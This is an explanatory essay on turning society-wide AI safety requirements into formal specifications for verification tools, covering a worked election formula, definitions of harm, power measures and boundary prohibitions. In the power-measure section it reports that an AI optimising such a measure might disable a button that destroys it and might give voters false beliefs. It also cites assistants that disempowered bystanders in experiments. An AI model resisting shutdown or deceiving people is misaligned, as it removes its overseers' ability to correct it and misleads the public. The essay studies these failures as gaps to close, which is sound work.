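# Writing society-wide safety requirements for AI in a form that verification tools can check

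## What a verification tool needs, and why society-wide requirements are hard to supply

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a modelled system satisfies a stated property. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Someone must first write the property in a formal language, as a specification. A specification for a computer chip might require that two processor cores never work from conflicting copies of the same piece of memory.

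Some AI safety researchers would like to use the method on much larger requirements, such as that an AI system does not deceive the public or strip people of control over their own institutions. Such requirements, called societal-scale safety criteria, concern the condition of a whole population or its institutions, whereas most safety rules concern one user or one device. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a related distinction in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said that safety in the usual sense is about acute events such as a car crash, which happen at one place and one moment, while many of the ways to ruin a society take years.

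Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write society-wide safety requirements for AI in mathematics. Some would build them from formal definitions of concepts like harm. Others would settle for a short list of prohibitions, or would have a machine learn the requirements from people. Still others doubt that a formula helps at all.

### System, environment, property

A verification tool needs three inputs, labelled here as in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017): a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to check, Φ. The tool returns YES or NO, depending on whether S satisfies Φ when it runs in E. A NO usually comes with a counterexample, a step-by-step run of the system that ends in a violation of Φ. Some tools attach a proof certificate to a YES.

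A YES holds only for S in E. If E leaves out something that happens in reality, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer covers the real system. The standard defence among verification engineers is nondeterminism. They model an unknown as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and require the proof to cover every one. For a device driver, E might allow the hardware to send any signal at any time. This model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it permits everything the real hardware can do and probably much that it can't. A property that holds for every behaviour in the model therefore also holds for the real hardware.

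A model of the environment that allows too many behaviours produces false alarms. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A model loose enough to cover every behaviour of the surrounding traffic will produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. If any other driver may swerve at any instant, for example, the model will include a crash whatever the system S does. Human drivers are a large part of the problem, because their behaviour varies and nobody has a model of it with known accuracy. S can also be hard to model. In the classic successes of verification, it was a circuit or a C program, known exactly. A trained neural network is far harder to reduce to something tractable, and it may change as new data arrive.

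Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that extends this scheme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is Φ. The world model replaces E and must also describe how the system's outputs change its surroundings. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, over-approximated where feasible.

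Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, such as "Asked about polling day, the service never prints a date other than the official one." Many of the properties people want relate inputs to what then happens in the world. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation occurs, a sound upper bound on the probability of one, or, more weakly, an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. All of these are relative to the world model.

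### Reading one formula

The example that follows is an invention for illustration, and does not come from the literature. An AI information service answers questions from the public during the eight weeks before an election. Somebody wants to limit how many voters end up with a wrong idea of when or where to vote. One way to write the limit is

P≤0.001 [ F≤8 weeks (m ≥ 0.10) ]

where m is the share of eligible voters who hold a false belief about when or where to vote.

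The notation follows probabilistic computation tree logic, one of the specification languages that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. It adds probabilities to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

The innermost part, (m ≥ 0.10), is true at any moment when at least a tenth of voters are mistaken, and false otherwise. The letter F stands for "finally" and means "at some point". A run is one possible course of events starting at the launch of the service, and F≤8 weeks (m ≥ 0.10) describes a run in which m reaches 10% within eight weeks, even if only for an afternoon. The outer part, P≤0.001, limits the total probability of all such runs to one in a thousand. That number is a share of possible courses of events, not of voters. The logic also has an operator G, for "globally", which means "at every moment".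 With G, the same requirement becomes P≥0.999 [ G≤8 weeks (m < 0.10) ], which means that the share of mistaken voters must stay below a tenth throughout the eight weeks with probability at least 0.999.

A world model small enough to work through by hand shows what a verifier does with this. Each week the electorate is calm, has a rumour circulating with m still under 10%, or is in breach because m has reached 10%. A calm week has a 0.01 chance of being followed by a rumour. A rumour has a 0.01 chance of becoming a breach a week later, and otherwise it dies out. Starting from calm, there are seven weeks in which a rumour can appear and still become a breach within eight weeks. Each of these has a probability of about 0.01 × 0.01, for a total of roughly 0.0007. This is under 0.001, so the verifier returns YES.

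Suppose nobody knows whether rumours start at a rate of 0.01 or 0.02 a week. If this uncertainty is treated as nondeterminism, the proof has to cover both rates. At the higher rate the total comes to about 0.0014, and the answer is NO. The verdict depends on how readily people turn a wrong answer from the service into a public rumour, and finding that out is harder than doing the calculation.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and want the guarantee to include that uncertainty. Their simplest illustration is a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property proved over n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the election is divided into 56 daily steps and the model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong each day, the guarantee drops to about 0.945, which is too low to support a tolerance of one in a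 thousand. To keep the model's error within that tolerance, ε would have to be below about 0.00002 a day. Engineers may reach such figures for a sensor, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish any value of ε for a model of an electorate.

### The same formula for a car

Replace the voters with a vehicle and the formula keeps its shape:

P≤0.001 [ F≤1 hour (d < 2 metres) ]

Here d is the distance from the moving car to the nearest object. Seshia and colleagues call a minimum-distance property straightforward to specify, and Dalrymple and colleagues count collision avoidance in robotics among the specifications that engineers routinely write. They contrast this with a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on scattered facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

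Instruments can measure every term in the car's formula. A laser scanner measures d and a clock measures the hour, so an engineer can work out from the property which sensors the car needs to check its own compliance. No instrument measures m in that way. A survey can estimate it from a sample, some days late, but it records what people say they believe, which may differ from what they do believe.

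Self-driving cars are still hard to verify, because E includes other drivers, which raises the problems described above. But two teams who disagree about how drivers behave will still agree on what counts as two metres, so they disagree only about the environment model. In the election case, they could also disagree about which voters to count.

When a property of a component is hard to define, Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. This works well for cars. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but the outcome for the whole vehicle is a distance, which can be defined exactly, so the camera software can go without an exact specification of its own. The approach works badly for an information service. A good answer to a voter's question is difficult to define, and the effect of the answers on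 the public is a matter of beliefs, which are even harder to define.

### Direction 3 of ARCHES

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) briefly discusses the idea of giving society-wide criteria to verification tools. The report considers how each of twenty-nine research directions might reduce the risk of human extinction. Direction 3 is formal verification for machine learning systems.

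Critch and Krueger want proof because some tests are out of the question. "Will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" is, they write, "not an experiment one would like to actually run". Other branches of engineering face milder versions of the problem, so approving a bridge or a rocket takes arguments from physics as well as tests of its parts. For example, if one force is under 100 newtons and another is under 200, then together they are under 300. Writing the argument out also exposes the assumptions whose failure would bring the bridge down. Critch and Krueger add that some people think social media should have had such an assessment before it spread, because it can affect national elections.

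The analogy is useful but limited, because a bridge builder already has the necessary physics, while the inputs for society-wide criteria still have to be developed. Critch and Krueger cover these inputs in one sentence, writing that formal specification of such criteria may need input from many other directions, such as human cognitive models, human belief inference and rigorous coordination models. They do not explain what each would contribute, and Direction 3 contains little more on the subject apart from a warning that developers should not see every specification in advance. The election formula can be used to work out where the inputs would go.

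Belief inference, which means working out what people believe from what they say and do, would supply m. Critch and Krueger give the example of a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy. A sensible intern concludes that the doctor has forgotten the allergy, not that the doctor wants to hurt the patient. The same ambiguity arises throughout the election. A citizen who stays at home on polling day may have had the wrong date, or may not have wanted to vote. The two cases look identical to an observer, but only the mistaken belief about the date belongs in m.

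Human cognitive models are mathematical models of how people attend, remember, reason and choose. They would supply the numbers that were made up for the toy model, above all the chance that an answer from the service changes what somebody believes. In the ARCHES example, a busy executive replies to a long email without reading its last line, and an assistant guesses that this happened. A voter can miss the last line of an answer from the service in the same way. If that line contains the correction, whether it lowers m depends on how far people read. Without some model of how far they read, the verifier cannot compute the probability that P≤0.001 is supposed to limit.

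Coordination models describe how several agents communicate, follow norms and act together. Checking the F≤8 weeks part of the formula requires them because m is a share of a population, and how it changes over eight weeks depends on how people and AI services interact. Voters repeat things to each other, one AI service may copy another's mistake, and a correction may spread faster or slower than the error did. The fit is looser here than for the other two inputs. Critch and Krueger wrote Direction 13 about teams of AI systems that serve a single goal, whereas voters, campaigns and competing services share no goal. They also remark that the methods of the time did not seem well suited to including humans.

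So only belief inference contributes directly to the property. Cognitive and coordination models go into the world model, but they still matter for specifying criteria. A formula can mention m only if the world model contains a quantity m, and that quantity is of little use unless the model also determines how it changes. For the election, Φ and E therefore have to be written together, whereas for the car one can write Φ first.

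The figures 0.10, 0.001 and eight weeks still have to be set, and they won't come from any model of human thinking. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's own risk criteria, ideally settled by collective deliberation.

### Proof in late 2026

Finding the proof used to be a large part of the work of verification. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software required highly specialised labour, and they hoped that AI systems would take over much of it.

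AI systems now do a great deal of the proving in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about the logic problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT instance is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the problem is to decide whether any assignment meets them all. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Three weeks before the announcement, the company had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, some of them with Lean proofs. Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that the model had solved under 10% of the problems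 people gave it.

The refutation won't make verification tools faster, even though they use solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm attaining the refutation's main bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size. Verification stands to gain instead the ability to produce long machine-checked proofs on demand.

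Proving that a large neural network has some property is very different from proving a theorem about 3-SAT. An open problem in mathematics has a short statement about exactly defined objects, whereas a frontier language model is an enormous table of numbers produced by training, and there may be no compact reason why it behaves well. The network may also lack the property, in which case a stronger prover will not help. In 2020 Critch and Krueger could cite methods for bounding how far a network's output moves under small changes to its input, and for proving or refuting certain statements about simple kinds of network. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged that formal and quantitative verification could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The proofs of autumn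 2026 have since weakened one of the grounds for that judgement, the scarcity of expert labour, but the size of the networks and the vagueness of the properties have not changed.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by proving things about the code surrounding the network. Song and colleagues mention AI-written code, the scaffolding around a model, and containment measures. The election service could have a small program that fills in every polling date and address from the official register, so that the network never writes them. Engineers could then prove that those fields always match the register, whatever the network does, and could probably do so easily with today's tools. This guarantee would be useful, but it only relates inputs to outputs. Getting from it to m still requires knowing what voters read, what they remember and whom else they listen to.

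As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in errors in the statement being proved. Song and colleagues use an old distinction from systems engineering between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof checker deals with verification by confirming that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant.

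Mathematicians have been checking by hand all autumn whether formal statements match the results they are meant to express. Szeider left the correctness of the refutation to others and checked its Lean statement, which expressed the intended result but with a weaker bound than the paper's. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in topology, by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere in its topology but not in its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the machine-checked theorem covers one such space, while the accompanying papers assert infinitely many. OpenAI also gave two routes to the disproof, and Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, pointed out that only one of them had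 a Lean proof so far. Specialists spotted these small discrepancies within days.

Putting ordinary knowledge into formal language takes work of its own, even in mathematics. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow described a step in a well-known proof that was so obvious an earlier post had left it out, yet was very complicated to formalise. Before *Complexity and Lean* was published, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder theorem in the same area, and Fortnow added that readers might as well ignore the post. So formalisation is getting easier too, at least where the concepts already have definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help with safety specifications as well, for instance by searching for cases in which two candidate versions give different answers. In the election example, such a search might find a voter who has the right date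 but thinks the polls close at six when they close at eight. Someone would still have to decide whether that voter counts towards m. Szeider could compare the Lean text with a hypothesis that complexity theorists had stated precisely in 1999, but there is no agreed definition of that kind for a misled voter.

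## The view that a broad criterion can be built from formal definitions

Some researchers think that the terms of a society-wide criterion can have exact definitions too, and that a broad requirement can be built from those definitions.

The rule that an AI system must never harm anyone is hard to formalize because it depends on what counts as harm and what counts as causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that formal definitions of both would turn the rule into a well-defined specification. Computer scientists already have definitions of causation that a program can evaluate. Adding a measure of how well off people are makes it possible to define harm to one person, and a way of combining that measure across people extends the definition to a society. The guaranteed safe AI scheme can accommodate such definitions because it formally treats a specification as any rule that assigns a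 number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and an AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions).

A developer who leaves "harm" undefined because it seems too vague for mathematics still has to apply the word, or train a network that does. The vagueness then sits in people's judgments or the training data, where it is harder to inspect than in a written definition. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. A regulator or campaign group can also read a written definition and object to a particular clause.

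Nobody has completed this programme. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a comprehensive specification as something to work towards. They say that writing the definitions by hand "may still be feasible", and they cite work on harm as a partial attempt. They call their own summary of that work "just a starting point" and say that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

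### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. The last column below is an invented example that applies their scale to the election service.

| Level | Kind of specification | For the election service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company launches the service and waits for complaints |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions and preferences | A panel reads sample answers and says whether they seem fair |
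| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not mislead voters", with a language model as judge |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Every polling date matches the official register |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | The election formula, with a network that estimates m |
| 5 | A formula in parts, which AI writes and people audit in full | AI drafts definitions of "eligible" and "mistaken", and officials check each one |
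| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A definition of misleading the public on any subject |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The election is one case among all others |

Level 3 is achievable. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably works only inside a permitted area. Broad criteria belong at levels 5 and 6. The paper offers no method for reaching level 7, which is best read as the end of the scale.

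The paper's specifications become vaguer as its sample applications become broader. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is that both versions do the same thing, which has an exact meaning in simple cases. For an AI system that designs climate interventions, the specification is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, and the paper gives no formula for either.

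### Harm to one person

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) defend the concept of harm, which the philosopher Ben Bradley had called a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace. Halpern also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper. The three wanted a formal definition partly because they thought autonomous systems have no informal understanding of harm. That argument is weaker now that language models use the word sensibly in conversation, but a proof still needs a definition.

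They start from a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each, showing how its value depends on the others. One variable is the outcome for the person concerned, and each possible outcome has a utility between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The model also includes a default utility, d, which is roughly what the person could normally expect. An action x harms the person if two conditions hold:

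1. The actual outcome o is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
2. There is an alternative action x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

Suppose a voter asks the election service where to vote, gets the wrong address and therefore does not vote. Voting has utility 1, not voting has utility 0, and the default utility is 1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default, and a correct answer would have led to a better outcome, so the service harmed her.

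For the second condition, it is not enough to ask whether she would have voted if the service had answered correctly, because that simple test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose a neighbour was about to convince her of the same wrong address that evening. She would have missed the vote either way, so on the simple test the service did no harm. Halpern's definition of causation allows the analyst to hold some facts as they actually were while changing the action. In fact the neighbour did not mislead her, because she already believed the wrong address. If that fact is held fixed and the service's answer is corrected, she votes, so the service did cause the outcome. Society-wide criteria need to handle such cases because false information usually has more than one source, and the simple test could clear each source on the grounds that another would have misled people anyway.

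Whether an act counts as harm then depends mostly on the default. Beckers and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, which hardly harms Robin. In the second, Batman chooses not to tip a waiter, which harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same in all these cases and only the default differs. Similarly, if an election service never reminds anyone to vote, whether it harms the people who forget depends on whether voters are entitled to a reminder.

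Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, and they deliberately give no general method for choosing a default. That is reasonable in a dispute after the event, because the two sides can use the definition to see exactly what they disagree about. But a verifier cannot start until someone has filled in d for every person and situation the specification covers.

The verdict also depends on which alternative actions the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is slightly injured. The manufacturer's model contains two options, the fence and a much worse collision. Bob's model adds a third, in which the car alerts him and he steers clear. Under their definition, Bob is harmed in both models. They also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would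 not have turned out even worse, and Bob is strictly harmed only in his own model. A developer who writes the world model could therefore avoid a finding of strict harm by leaving options out.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the yes-or-no definition into an amount. For a given alternative outcome o′, the harm is

max( 0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o) )

and the total is the largest value over all the alternatives that satisfy the causal condition. In words, harm is the shortfall below the default, or below the best that could have happened if even that was under the default. Say a waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is a $20 tip, or 0.2. A customer with only $5 in cash who leaves $1 does harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. A customer with $30 does no harm by leaving $20, although a rule of maximising the waiter's utility would demand all $30. A safety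 requirement ought to work like this, with a point at which the system has done enough.

Changing the default can reverse a decision. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, while surgery restores full health if it succeeds but has a 10% chance of killing the patient. If the default is full health, the drug's harm is 0.5 and surgery's expected harm is 0.1, so surgery is safer. If the default is 0.5 because the patient is used to the drug, the drug's harm is 0 and surgery's expected harm is 0.05, so the drug is safer.

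Deciding whether an action caused harm can also be computationally hard, in the worst case at least as hard as 3-SAT. Beckers and colleagues expect that real cases will have few variables, or that large populations will contain enough people in similar positions to simplify the computation. They give no worked example to support this for a whole electorate.

### A rival definition

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action where Beckers and colleagues use a default utility. They ask how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, such as giving no treatment, and count only the cases where the person would have been better off. A decision-maker then maximises

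V = U − λh

where U is utility, h is harm and λ says how averse to harm the decision-maker is. With λ = 0, a unit of harm cancels against a unit of benefit. With λ = 1, the decision-maker demands two units of expected benefit for each unit of expected harm.

Both teams analyse the same example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1.

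Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with doing nothing. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, so its harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20%, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10%. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options and take being cured as the default. On their account, Treatment 2 harms the full 20%, because it causes their deaths. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and four-fifths of those would have survived on Treatment 2.

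Treatment 1 is less harmful under both definitions, so either can be used to choose between the treatments. But whether a treatment meets a specification with a fixed limit can depend on the definition. If a rule allowed harm to at most 15% of patients, both treatments would pass under one definition and fail under the other.

Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm if the default action is no treatment. By the same reasoning, if the election service's default action is to give no answer, it does no harm by refusing every question, even when voters need answers. Beckers and colleagues also object that if the default action is to follow the guidelines, Richens and colleagues must conclude that a doctor who follows them does no harm, even when the patient has a rare and terrible reaction.

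The definition from Richens and colleagues has the advantage that a default action is easier to specify than a default level of welfare. A company can say what its service does when it is switched off, but people agree much less about how well informed a voter is entitled to be. Both definitions, however, need a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, and Richens and colleagues stress that outcome statistics alone cannot supply one. For example, a trial can show that 80% of patients survive on each treatment without showing which of the patients who died would have survived on the other treatment.

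### From one person to a society

The simplest measure of harm to a society is the sum of the expected harm to each person. Even this measure avoids a notorious result of adding up utilities, which favours killing a healthy passer-by to give his organs to five patients who each need a different one. If everyone's current state of health is the default, killing him is a harm and leaving the patients as they are is not.

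Beckers and colleagues then show where the sum is misleading. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected total, 1, as a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, but most people are far more troubled by the policy that singles out a victim. The sum also doesn't depend on who the victims are. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, the sum is the same whether they all come from one poor minority or from across the population.

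They discuss two repairs. One is to adjust each probability by a weighting function before adding them up, since people treat small risks as either larger or smaller than they are. The philosopher Alastair Norcross described a case in which 5 million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, for five expected deaths in total. People are unconcerned if the risk comes from driving to the pharmacy, but alarmed if it comes from poisonous gas. Different weights can reproduce both reactions, but a specification has to use one weight, and the psychology doesn't show which reaction is right. The second repair is to add a penalty whenever the average harm within a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin.

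Neither repair deals with the risk of a single enormous disaster. Suppose that one plan is certain to kill 1,000 people, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000,000. The expected totals are equal:

1 × 1,000 = 1,000 deaths

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths

If both plans apply to the same million people, and the first plan's victims are drawn at random, each person's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 under either plan. Weighting each person's risk therefore cannot distinguish the plans, and no group fares worse than any other. Only a criterion about joint outcomes can distinguish them, because under the second plan everybody dies together. Other industries use such criteria, called societal risk curves, to limit how often events of each size may occur.

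The election formula is also of this kind. If 1% of voters are certain to be misled, m is 0.01 and the service passes. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that everyone is misled, the expected share is again 1%, but the service fails because the probability that m ≥ 0.10 is 0.01, ten times the limit.

The formula does have the other defect, because it is blind to groups. If speakers of a minority language make up 8% of the electorate and the service misleads all of them, m is 0.08 and the service passes. A version of the group penalty can fix this. Let b be the share of mistaken voters in the worst-affected group on an agreed list:

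P≤0.001 [ F≤8 weeks (m ≥ 0.10 or b ≥ m + 0.05) ]

With b = 1 and m = 0.08, the service now fails. Someone has to draw up the list of groups, and a longer list is not always better. Beckers and colleagues suggest that it might include every small set of people, to protect individuals. But under this formula, a single mistaken voter would then make the service fail, because that voter is a group of one in which everybody is mistaken.

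### Measuring power instead of harm

All these definitions need a utility for each person. Another approach measures how much people are able to do, whatever they want. It suits the other requirement introduced earlier, that AI should not strip people of control.

Such a measure has to cover people who never chose to use the system. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants in small grid worlds to increase one user's control over events while a bystander was present. They measured control as empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. The assistant's objective did not include harming the bystander, but in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less control than under a reference assistant.

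Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that covers a whole population. For one person with n possible goals, power is

W = log₂ ( V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + … + Vₙ^ζ )

where each V is the probability that the person would reach that goal if they pursued it, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, and the paper uses 2. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

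Suppose a voter has five possible goals: voting for any one of four candidates, or staying at home. If she knows the date and can get to the polls, she has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If confusion about the date halves her chance of turning up on the right day, the sum is 4 × 0.5² + 1 = 2, and she has 1 bit. If she is convinced of the wrong date, she can only stay at home, and she has 0 bits. The measure therefore reflects how a false belief limits what she can do, and nobody has to specify how much voting is worth to her.

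To combine people at one moment, Heitzig and Potham use

U = −( Σ 2^(−ξW) )^η

with the sum running over everyone. They set ξ to 1 and η to 1.1, and the AI system then aims for a high discounted total of U over time. People with little power dominate the sum, and η discourages the system from trading power now against power later. The choice of ξ is meant to protect a person's last real choice. Two people with 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it.

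The protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that a person's last choice is safe against gains by k other people if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. For an electorate of 50 million, ξ would have to be about 26. The total would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power, and the system would ignore nearly everyone else.

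The 2026 paper is also the better example of building a criterion from parts. Heitzig and Potham start with conditions such as "moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total", and prove that only one family of formulas, with a few parameters to choose, satisfies them all. People who dislike the formula can look for the condition they reject.

The experimental evidence is thin. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a grid world with one robot and one human stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but with only one human, the experiment did not test how the formula combines the measure across people. The 2026 paper adds proofs and small worked cases and leaves larger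 tests to a companion paper.

The 2026 paper's most useful suggestion for a verifier, made only briefly, is that the measure could serve as a constraint. An AI system would pursue some other task on condition that long-term human power never fell below its starting level. This fits Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that any specification be one a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. Heitzig and Potham warn that the constraint may be impossible to meet.

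They acknowledge gaps in the measure. It leaves out people's ability to affect the power of others, which is much of what politics is about. An AI system might acquire more power than the humans it serves, and the formula would count this only if humans lost power as a result. The system would probably disable a button that destroys it, on the grounds that people are better off with its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when the truth would make coordination harder, for example by telling voters that their neighbours will all come in the evening, so that some of them come in the morning instead. A society that also wanted protection from deception would need a separate rule against it.

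The choice of measure can change what an assistant prefers. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with great influence over things nobody cares about to one that lets people reach every goal they might have. The paper also compares three measures in random simulated environments: empowerment, the goal-based measure, and how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. The three scores were correlated, but agreed on the best situation only about half the time. The paper does not claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

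They do offer a lower bound that an operator could compute for a running system. It uses only the rate at which people who pursue a goal achieve it and the rate at which they would achieve it by chance, both of which come from interaction logs. The bound is therefore far easier to obtain than m, but it covers only people who use the system. Bystanders like those in the experiments of Yang and colleagues may leave no logs.

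## The view that a short list of prohibitions is enough

The definitions of harm and power described above have to work in ordinary cases as well as terrible ones. David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has proposed a less demanding specification that would leave out what makes a society good and mainly list what an AI system must never bring about. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan, which Dalrymple proofread, includes his comparison with hearing. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect a listener's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

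Dalrymple also appeals to the history of law. People's informal judgements of outcomes are inconsistent, and he thinks societies reduced bad behaviour largely by defining what counts as definitely bad in increasingly formal terms.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The plan depends on an assumption that Dalrymple calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties). It concerns trajectories, which are finite courses of events in the world model. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features f₁, …, fₙ, each giving every trajectory a score of zero or less, that meets three conditions:

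1. People can understand the features.
2. If every score is near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is very likely, meaning that humanity survives with its future intact.
3. Keeping every score at zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

A score of zero means no violation, and lower scores mean worse ones. The election limit fits this form. If M is the highest value that m, the share of mistaken voters, reaches during the eight weeks, the feature could be

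f = min( 0, 0.10 − M )

which is 0 when the peak is 8% and −0.03 when it is 13%. A peak of 2% scores no better than one of 8%.

Conditions 2 and 3 are in tension, because each addition to the list makes safety more likely but also makes it harder to keep all the scores at zero. A feature that went negative whenever anybody died would be useless, because people will die whatever the AI system does. Dalrymple is looking for a property stronger than "don't kill everyone" and weaker than everything humanity would endorse after ideal reflection, and he thinks there is plenty of room between the two. He also allows for a start-up period in which the scores count only the difference that the AI system's actions make.

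A verifier could check a system against the features, but it could not check condition 2, because the hypothesis contains no formal definition of existential safety. People have to judge whether good scores would mean a safe world. Dalrymple offered the hypothesis as plausible but did not provide a finished list for them to judge.

### Boundaries around people and groups

Dalrymple hoped that much of the list could be prohibitions on violating boundaries. Many bad actions intrude on something that a person or group ought to control, such as a body, a home or a country. Critch (2022) defined boundaries mathematically in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*.

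It uses a concept from statistics, the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket around something is a set of variables such that anyone who knows their values can learn nothing more about the inside from facts about the outside. Critch splits the world at each moment into an interior V, an environment E, and a boundary with two parts. The outside acts on the interior through the passive part, P, and the interior acts on the outside through the active part, A. For a person, P might include the eyes and ears, and A the hands and voice.

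With a perfect boundary, E influences V and A only by way of P. Critch measures departures from this as infiltration, which he aggregates over time from the quantity

I( V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P )

Here V′ and A′ are the states a moment later. The formula gives the number of bits of information E provides about them to someone who already knows V, A and P. Suppose a hidden device tosses a fair coin and, on heads, stimulates a person's brain directly, with an unmistakable effect. The toss provides one bit of information about the person's next state that did not come through the senses, so infiltration is one bit. Exfiltration is the matching measure of leaks in the other direction, such as when a scanner reads someone's thoughts.

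Infiltration above zero means that something has crossed a boundary, but not necessarily that the boundary has been violated. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each does so through its own decision process, the DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. Likewise, in the online dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple (known online as "davidad") points out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even if the patient had consented. Critch's more ambitious idea, "boundary protocols", would allow for consent. Dalrymple considers it better than his own version but does not see how to work out the mathematics.

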